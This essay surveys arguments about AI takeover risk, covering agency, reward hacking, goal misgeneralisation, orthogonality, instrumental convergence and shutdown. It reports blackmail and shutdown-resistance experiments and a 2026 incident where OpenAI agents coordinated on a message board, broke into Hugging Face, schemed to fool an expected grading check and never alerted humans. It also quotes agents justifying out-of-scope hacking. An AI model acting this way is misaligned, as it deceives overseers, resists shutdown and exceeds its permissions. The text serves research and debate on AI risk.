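A system is goal-directed in the most basic sense if it seeks out some state in many different situations and restores it after a disturbance, so that people can predict its behaviour better by attributing the goal to it. Bacteria pass this test because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A chess program passes too, because assuming that it is trying to capture the queen is often the best available way to predict its next move. A pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking any state. In a more demanding sense, a goal-directed system works out which outcomes are valuable and which actions lead to them, instead of repeating whatever worked before.

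The other four dimensions describe how well a system can pursue its goals. Autonomy is the ability to act without someone starting it each time, and to pick up new goals from experience, as a cat does. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person carrying out its suggestions. Planning requires recognizing that an outcome can be worth reaching because of what it makes possible later. Intentionality, the most demanding of the five, is acting for reasons that the system can examine and reject. None of these makes a system an agent if it has no goal. For example, a robot that chooses its movements at random isn't an agent, even if it needs nobody's help.

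Dung thinks the first four dimensions matter for a takeover, because a system that lacks any of them is easier to stop. If it acts only when prompted, people can stop prompting it. If it needs people to carry out its plans, they can refuse once they notice what the plans are. He thinks such a system could still be dangerous. It might deceive the people who help it or find ways to become more independent, and people might use it to kill others.

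His examples of systems low in autonomy and efficacy are chatbots that wait for a prompt and produce only text. Similar models have more of both once developers give them tools and enough computing power to work for days.

Dung excludes consciousness from the five dimensions, partly because nobody knows how to test for it and including it would make agency just as hard to detect. He leaves open whether a system could in fact reach the highest level of all five without being conscious.

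Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion connect loss of control with machines becoming conscious, sentient or self-aware. According to one paper, AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues take such claims as a sign of how speculative the literature is. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but it doesn't weaken Carlsmith's argument or Dung's, because a system that plans well and pursues the wrong goal is just as dangerous if it feels nothing. Nor does the system need to be malicious, since it could harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goal, as a developer harms frogs by draining a marsh to build houses.

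Some philosophers doubt that current systems are agents in any serious sense. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that these systems lack genuine agency because they operate within the rigid boundaries of objectives that people programmed into them. Part of this dispute is about what "agent" means. Facal (2026), in the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, observes that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has a point of view or moral responsibility, while philosophers usually expect more. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether a system is an agent even if they agreed on everything it will do. But the claim about rigid boundaries concerns how systems behave, and the incidents of 2026 are evidence against it.

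### Building tools instead

If agency is what makes AI dangerous, and agency comes in degrees, developers could try to build AI with less of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driver free to ignore it. Agents and tools both calculate the best action, but an agent then performs it, while a tool shows it to the user along with its probable results and the alternatives. Karnofsky saw no reason why a far more intelligent system could not also work as a tool.

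In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or checking a design. Some services would design and test new ones, so AI could improve AI without any single system having long-term plans. The whole collection might be superintelligent even though no part of it pursued a goal beyond its current task.

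In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen replied to the tool proposal by arguing that agents will win in the market. People are slow, he argued, so a trading firm whose program waits for a human to approve each trade will lose to a firm whose program doesn't. He also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because an agent can choose what data to collect, what experiments to run and how long to think about a problem, whereas a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. On this view, even a company that wants only good advice has a reason to build an agent.

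Branwen has been right about the market so far. AI companies now compete to sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and Dung also notes strong financial and scientific incentives to make systems more agentic. Another difficulty for Drexler's proposal is that it depends on bounded tasks staying bounded, as the July attack on Hugging Face illustrates. OpenAI had given each of its agents a single narrow task and meant to keep them apart, but many of them found one another and started working together. Drexler could fairly answer that these agents were not services in his sense, because their tasks required open-ended exploration and some had budgets for several days of work, neither of which a translation service needs.

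### How much goal-directedness is useful

Branwen's argument shows that buyers want some agency, but not how much. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, lists weak points in the case for takeover in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace argues that people mean one thing by "goal-directed" when they explain why companies will build such systems and another when they explain why the systems would be deadly.

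The deadly kind of goal-directed system is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best promotes one consistent ranking of outcomes. It would have a reason to control anything that gave it any influence over the outcome. But no physical system can do the necessary calculations, so every real system that pursues goals, including every human being, falls short of being a utility maximiser. Grace calls these real systems pseudo-agents and imagines a range of them, from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also opens and closes the windows, to one that renovates the house, funds research and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

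Much useful work doesn't require a strongly goal-directed system. Grace describes a household robot made entirely of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". With enough of these it could tidy a house reliably, but it would never look for a new way of tidying or try to make itself more consistent. She also imagines a more sophisticated system that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts sales and plans strategy, but it doesn't invent a technology for manipulating customers' brains, because people in that job don't.

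Grace also argues that the market could push towards less agentic systems. If highly agentic systems do more things their owners dislike, owners have a reason to buy milder ones. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She concedes that the market would still produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage would fall on people who aren't customers.

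One reply is that a partly goal-directed system would notice its own inconsistencies and repair them until it became a maximiser. Grace doubts that the repairs would always help. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and lowers the value of oranges to that of pears, its preferences still run in a circle. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, likewise points out that more intelligence doesn't necessarily bring more coherence. It adds that navigation systems and content recommenders are somewhat goal-directed but show no drive to preserve themselves.

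In August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Grace guessed that the AI systems of the time were closer to bundles of reflexes. If she was right, she wrote, people would mostly want systems that transform an input without trying to bring anything about, and AI would rarely do anything shocking. That description no longer fits, but her main point has held up better, because a system that works for several days to pass a test, and breaks rules to do it, is still far from seeking control of everything that could affect the result. She also observes that nobody has measured how goal-directed AI would have to be to cause a disaster, or how strongly training and the market push AI to be goal-directed.

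### Where unintended goals come from

Engineers often train AI by reinforcement learning. The system tries things, a program scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The score is a substitute for what the engineers want, and a system can sometimes score highly without doing what they want, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles there, on fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

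A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the score is exactly right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to run and jump through a game level to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had always earned the same score, so the agent could not have learned from the scores which goal was correct.

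Engineers can sometimes find a faulty scoring rule by reading it. They can't find a goal that generalises wrongly this way, because the system's behaviour looks perfect until the situation changes. In the worst case, the system detects that it is in training and behaves well only until its release, and its real goal could be almost anything.

Grace accepts that this case would be dangerous, but expects the error to be small otherwise. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. A machine that had all of them except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace answers that human faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose looks terrible, yet networks trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. People may forget boredom when they write down their values from memory, but nothing would lead a network that learns from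 examples to make the same mistake. This reply is good for systems that imitate human examples, but weaker for systems that learn from a score, because the boat agent had plenty of experience and all of it reinforced the wrong behavior.

Modern agents learn partly from examples and partly from scores. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes how an unwanted habit appeared during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent kept working for a long time and tried to break into a shared software service to get internet access. Four days later another agent needed a missing protein file and left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own.

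The model behind most of the July attack was trained while these notes and unintended internet access were available. If they helped some agents finish their tasks, training would have strengthened the habit of looking for them. This explanation is likely but not established, and the independent investigation that followed did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Blackmail and shutdown tests

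*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues working with Anthropic, tested whether models would act against the people in charge of them. The experiments had 16 models from several companies handle email at an invented firm. In the best-known version, the model's instructions included a goal of serving American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it with a system with a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

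When the researchers then removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail almost entirely disappeared. This shows that the models were responding to their situation. Because the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat, the result doesn't show that the models already wanted to survive or to blackmail anyone. The researchers had also left the model few other options and made the affair hard to miss. A model trained on novels and films may have continued a familiar plot. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation was contrived and said it knew of no such case in real use.

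In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was being tested. If its conclusion caused the difference, tests make models look safer than they are. But an existing inclination to blackmail might instead have led the model to treat the story as real.

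Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and described the animals in terms that assumed human-like minds. The blackmail study avoids part of this criticism because it had a control condition and many runs, but the criticism still applies to anyone who quotes the 96 per cent figure without describing the set-up.

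Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran simpler tests. In *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of easy mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

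Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When they repeated the test with instructions that put the shutdown first, the model stopped resisting. In Palisade's later tests, however, some newer models kept resisting even under explicit instructions, and resistance rose when the researchers told a model that it would never run again.

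The better explanation, at least for o3, is that it was trying to finish its task. This is less alarming than a desire to survive, because clearer instructions can correct it. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to switch the system off, and the theory of power-seeking predicts this behaviour from a system whose only goal is to complete its task. All the models in the first versions of these tests are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave better or worse.

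### The July attack on Hugging Face

Nobody designed the July attack to test whether AI would misbehave, so one of the main objections to the experiments doesn't apply to it. The fullest account of what the agents were doing is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Statements about what an agent believed or wanted summarise that reasoning.

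OpenAI had asked the agents to solve hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified flaw, and the instructions said that any other method would fail. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of those with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. One set up a message board, where roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

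Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the expected answer to any of the exercises, which they could have submitted for a perfect score. They held back because they believed the scoring program would check their transcripts and disqualify answers they had not earned. According to METR, OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find out there how it worked.

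METR based its judgement about motive partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Another AI system classified 97 of them as interested in the scoring program, including about 60 for which it was the main motive. About 30 were classified as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, so the figures are rough.

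In their messages, agents acknowledged that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a second vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Such objections rarely had much effect. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 already established on the board. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

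In most of this behaviour, the agents were using forbidden means to try to pass a test that OpenAI wanted them to pass. METR found no plan to rule anybody, and only rare and weak signs that the agents aimed to hide from people. The agents mostly tried to deceive the imaginary judge and automatic security checks.

The agents also behaved in ways that do not fit a drive to survive above all else. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs but would give the others useful information. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But a project can outlast the agents that work on it. When the agent that founded the board was running short of budget, it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of others.

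The agents' willingness to help one another is the closest thing in the record to a goal that nobody assigned. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. If that is the reason, training produced a motive that went well beyond its intended use, as the takeover argument predicts. This accidental discovery is a problem for the many plans for controlling AI that rely on using one system to watch another.

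The investigators could not read over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the attackers. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that this fell far short of the access that transport accident investigators get. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse. Most of the leading agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, so nobody knows what they would have done if their project had succeeded.

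OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the exercises. It points out that it had switched off safeguards that its public products use, and that the model responsible for most of the attack was a research prototype it never planned to release. But it also calls the incident a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on its report, and says that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The causes it lists include reward hacking and persistence on tasks that seem impossible. Customers want agents to be persistent, so a company can't simply train persistence away.

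### Other incidents in 2026

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to Anthropic's disclosure, which Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during security evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

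Anthropic had misconfigured those evaluations, which makes them harder to interpret than the July attack. A model in a hacking exercise is told to attack something, so if a set-up error leaves real companies within its reach, it may mistake one for part of the exercise and attack it. That would be a serious failure of containment but weak evidence of an unauthorised goal. Such a mistake does not explain what the OpenAI agents did, since many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

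METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and refers to an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute about unsanctioned behaviour in its cyber tests. METR has now documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The problem recurs, but how common it is remains unknown because nobody has published the number of runs in which agents behaved properly.

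To establish that a model has a lasting goal, researchers would have to find the same aim in unrelated tasks, including some where pursuing it earned no score. OpenAI's records come closest to such a comparison. The tasks involved a spreadsheet and a protein file in May, and hacking in July. In both months, agents that could not finish by permitted means tried forbidden ones and asked other agents for help. They worked in a similar way across tasks, but their aim each time was to finish the task at hand, and the published accounts do not show an agent pursuing the same private aim in both months. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would let them look directly for a lasting goal.

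## Would an AI with other goals seek power over humans?

Even if investigators found a lasting goal that nobody had given the system, that alone would not make it dangerous. An AI could secretly care about counting sand and never harm anyone. Dung's fourth premise is that a misaligned AI able to disempower humanity would try to. People usually support this premise with two theses that Bostrom set out in 2012: the orthogonality thesis, about which goals an intelligent system can have, and the instrumental convergence thesis, about what almost any goal would lead it to do.

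### The orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, with intelligence and goals pictured as perpendicular axes of a graph. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might be a better engineer and strategist than any human and use all its talent to turn the planet into paperclips.

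Bostrom's case for the thesis depends on defining intelligence narrowly, as skill in finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any end, just as someone good at logistics can organise famine relief or an invasion.

The orthogonality thesis undercuts the idea that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would be too wise to want to, but it claims only that a machine with both the ability and the desire is possible. Almost any string of eight characters could be a password, yet people don't choose passwords at random, and engineers don't choose an AI's training at random either. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) credit a similar observation to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. Human intentions, technical limits and training data will constrain the goals that AI systems develop, so safety depends on those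 goals rather than on the full range of possible ones. The evidence that they might be bad comes from cases like the boat race and the misplaced coin. The orthogonality thesis adds only that greater intelligence would not necessarily correct them.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard case for extinction risk is invalid. They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Combining them would then be the same mistake as concluding that riverbanks lend money because banks do.

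Müller and Cannon take "intelligence" in the premise about superintelligence to mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. In the premise about goals, they take "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goal one has.

Müller and Cannon then try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the prospect of losing control becomes doubtful. Programs such as AlphaZero already play board games far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider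 nothing beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could think of these things would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could consider whether its goal was a good one, but it would need a standard to judge by, and its only standard is its current goal. If someone urged a paperclip maximiser to protect ecosystems instead, it would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would nearly always keep the goal it had.

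Häggström describes an exception. A stronger AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The maximiser agrees at once, because agreeing leaves more paperclips than refusing would.

This answers the charge of invalidity, since Häggström has found one meaning on which both premises could be true, but it doesn't establish that they are. He admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute. He also says his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to obey. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström is sceptical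 of them. Even if they were all true, people might not be safe. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace humans with matter arranged to feel more of it.

His reply has another gap. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because dropping a goal does not make the agent fail to pursue any goal it still has. If they are right, a paperclip maximiser could stop pursuing paperclips without being irrational. But an AI that started with good goals could drop those too, so AI would be less predictable without being safer.

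Bales and colleagues reply to Müller and Cannon that some people in history had general intelligence and still threatened large parts of humanity, without ever going through self-examination that changed them. These cases show that the ability to reflect on goals is weak protection, though they don't show how often a superintelligence would use that ability. Müller and Cannon accept that a purely instrumental AI could cause very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

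### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because being switched off would stop it from winning games and more computing power would help it win more.

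Bostrom argued more generally that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems, for example, could use money to rent computers and hire research assistants. Most items on his list are forms of power, in the broad sense of being able to influence what happens.

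Some items may hold even if others don't. Bales and colleagues report an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it would face its own alignment problem, since it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. A more basic objection concerns what it means to "promote" a goal, or help with it. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, considers two leading accounts of promotion and argues that neither supports a dangerous version of Bostrom's thesis.

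### From useful power to disempowerment

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help an AI achieve almost any goal.
2. AI systems would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Bostrom's definition goes in a single sentence from power being useful to agents pursuing it. The takeover argument needs a stronger claim than either, because an AI that seeks a larger computing budget and then gets on with its work disempowers nobody. Thorstad draws a comparison with his own attitude to money. Money would help with many of his goals, and he very much hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness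 and other people's welfare. Even fewer people want to rule the world, and most would dislike it.

Whether an AI would seek power over humans therefore depends on how much else it cares about. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. The takeover argument requires a system that cares far too little about human control, or that cares so much about something else that a large enough amount of it would outweigh everything humans would lose.

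Suppose an AI assigns a value of minus 1,000 to the loss of human control and plus 1 to each extra tonne of paperclips. It will prefer to take control if that would yield more than 1,000 extra tonnes. If the total value it assigns to paperclips instead levels off at 500, it will never prefer to take control. Both AIs are misaligned and find power useful, but only the first is a threat to humanity.

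Defenders of the takeover argument reply that training could easily produce the threatening kind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, a chatbot model, and it refused on moral grounds. He infers that language models understand instructions too well to make such crude mistakes, and adds that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the kind that would lead to catastrophe.

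The refusal is weak evidence. It shows that the model has learned what people think of giving everyone cancer, but the dispute is about what a system would do if it stood to gain. In the July attack on Hugging Face, some agents wrote that the attack was outside their permitted scope and then continued it. Thorstad's observation about known cases is stronger, and the attack doesn't refute it because the agents were trying to pass a test.

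### A worked example

In 2021 the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to express the claim about power mathematically. In a simplified example, an AI must either accept shutdown or stay on. If it accepts, the only possible outcome is that it is off. If it stays on, it can choose to cure a disease, prove a theorem or make paperclips. It ranks the four outcomes without ties and does whatever leads to the one it ranks highest.

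Suppose we know nothing about the AI's goals, so that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most. Staying on is then best in three cases out of four. If there were 99 things to do while on, staying on would be best in 99 cases out of 100. This doesn't require the AI to fear shutdown, because being off is one outcome among many and the AI probably prefers another.

Turner and colleagues reason by swapping values between outcomes. If a ranking puts "off" first, exchanging "off" with any of the other three outcomes gives a ranking in which staying on is best. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes, 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour staying on.

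They define the power of a position, roughly, as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. In the example, if the four outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 in random order, an AI that accepts shutdown gets 1.5 on average. An AI that stays on can choose the best of the other three outcomes. It gets 3 unless "off" is worth 3, in which case it gets 2, for an average of 2.75.

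Their theorems extend this to agents that move through many states and collect rewards along the way. If one choice offers everything that another does, after some relabelling of the outcomes, at least as many ways of assigning rewards favour the first choice as the second. They conjectured from this, but did not prove, that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

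That conjecture covers the part that matters for a takeover, but the example does not support it. An AI that refuses to be switched off so that it can cure a disease has disobeyed, but it has not taken power over anyone. Thorstad argues that the theorems mostly support a different claim, that an AI already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. Power, as the theorems define it, is also useful to an AI with a benign goal such as saving the whales.

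Thorstad calls his second objection the Dreamland Problem. Suppose engineers replace the "off" state with a virtual world that the AI can never leave and that offers nine harmless pastimes, such as counting sheep. By the same counting, the AI would enter this world in nine cases out of twelve. If counting outcomes predicts behaviour, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if it fails here because a sensible AI would regard the nine pastimes as much the same, then the number of things the AI could do while switched on doesn't predict its behaviour either.

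### How training changes the result

The figure of three in four came from treating every outcome as equally likely to be valued most. Suppose instead that training favours accepting shutdown, so that 90 per cent of the systems it produces rank "off" first when someone asks them to stop. Staying on is then best for only 10 per cent of them. If the number of things a system could do while on rises from three to 99, the figure stays at 10 per cent as long as training is equally effective. Thorstad makes this point with the example of helping an old woman cross the road. He could rob, blackmail or murder her instead, but adding crimes to the list hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

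In 2023 the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the mathematics to cover trained systems. They assumed that a system learns to behave well in the situations it meets in training, and that every set of values compatible with that behaviour is equally likely. These assumptions leave the system's values in new situations completely open, so the researchers could construct new situations in which it would very probably avoid shutdown.

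*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. It argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one, because it has learned what snakes and theft are. Thorstad is right about that, but systems also generalize from the wrong feature, as the agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. So it matters how closely a real opportunity to seize power resembles anything the system met in training, where engineers can only stage imitations of one.

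A failure rate of 10 per cent would not be very reassuring, because Dung's argument requires only that some misaligned system tries to gain power. If twenty companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a system that resisted shutdown, the chance of at least one such system would be about 88 per cent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because companies use similar methods, and most systems that resist shutdown might do so only to finish their work.

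Turner has since expressed reservations about drawing such conclusions. According to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, he has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. The 2021 theorems describe behaviour that earns the most reward. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward in the past, which need not produce a system that seeks reward or finds the best way of getting it. A theorem about ideal behaviour may therefore not apply to a trained network. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many agents that don't behave ideally, but the extended results still concern most of the goals in some family and can't be used to predict what a particular system will do.

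Some researchers now directly train systems to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in simple grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that changes how long the game lasts. The trained agents chose more or less at random between short and long games, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. This removes the incentive to stay on, but the agents often passed up longer games that would have let them collect far more coins.

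### Agents with random goals

In 2021 Turner's group assumed that an agent adds up rewards over time. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow instead starts from ordinary decision theory and asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He finds that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later.

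These are tendencies, not guarantees, and they don't amount to the usual list. Gallow concludes that "we should not give better than even odds" to the agent choosing what promotes its survival. The biases he describes also conflict over plans for gaining power. In an online discussion of a draft, he explained that there are more such plans, because power leads to more choices, but that they also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

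In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. If one position allows everything another allows and more, a rational agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will take at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually counts as a gain in power by this measure, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, and so loses few or no options by staying alive.

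But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices without information about the agent's goals. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at one sixth.

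An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets 1 in the first position and five sixths in the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets a third in the first position and a half in the second. The two agents want different kinds of power, so someone who doesn't know which one they are dealing with cannot predict which position it will choose.

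This uncertainty largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents with random goals would be tempted by such power, unless pursuing it required very large sacrifices or they were already doing well. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much less in a world like today's, where even the strongest individuals cannot hope for absolute power and seeking it is dangerous. How strongly the thesis supports the prediction that an AI would attempt a takeover therefore depends on whether the AI could succeed.

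An AI could have absolute power without humans losing all of theirs. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so willing to defer to each other that any one of them could decide the toppings. In his sense, each has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. This is likely if an AI has goals that humans would stop it from pursuing.

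Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He also allows that a system might have an aversion to seeking power that would override power's usefulness. But he writes that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about".

### What a request to stop would change

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can interfere with their own shutdown button. If such an agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake, it will act to prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers the outcome of staying on. The theorem applies to a single agent with particular preferences, so it doesn't depend on counting possible goals.

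Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. His dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep working until a human asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. One reason is that people rarely order an emergency shutdown without cause, so the request is evidence that continuing would be disastrous. Another is that the AI may care about respecting what people want, in which case ignoring a request is worse than continuing when no one has asked it to stop.

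Both reasons apply only to certain agents. The request is useful evidence only to an AI that cares about the harm and thinks humans might know something it doesn't. A paperclip maximiser that is sure of its goal and methods would learn only that someone is about to interfere. Thorstad accepts that some agents might be like this, but thinks people who expect catastrophe have to argue that advanced AI would be so indifferent to human wishes. He considers failing to do everything people want a much smaller fault, and gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always obey him but will not eat him.

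### Resistance without random goals

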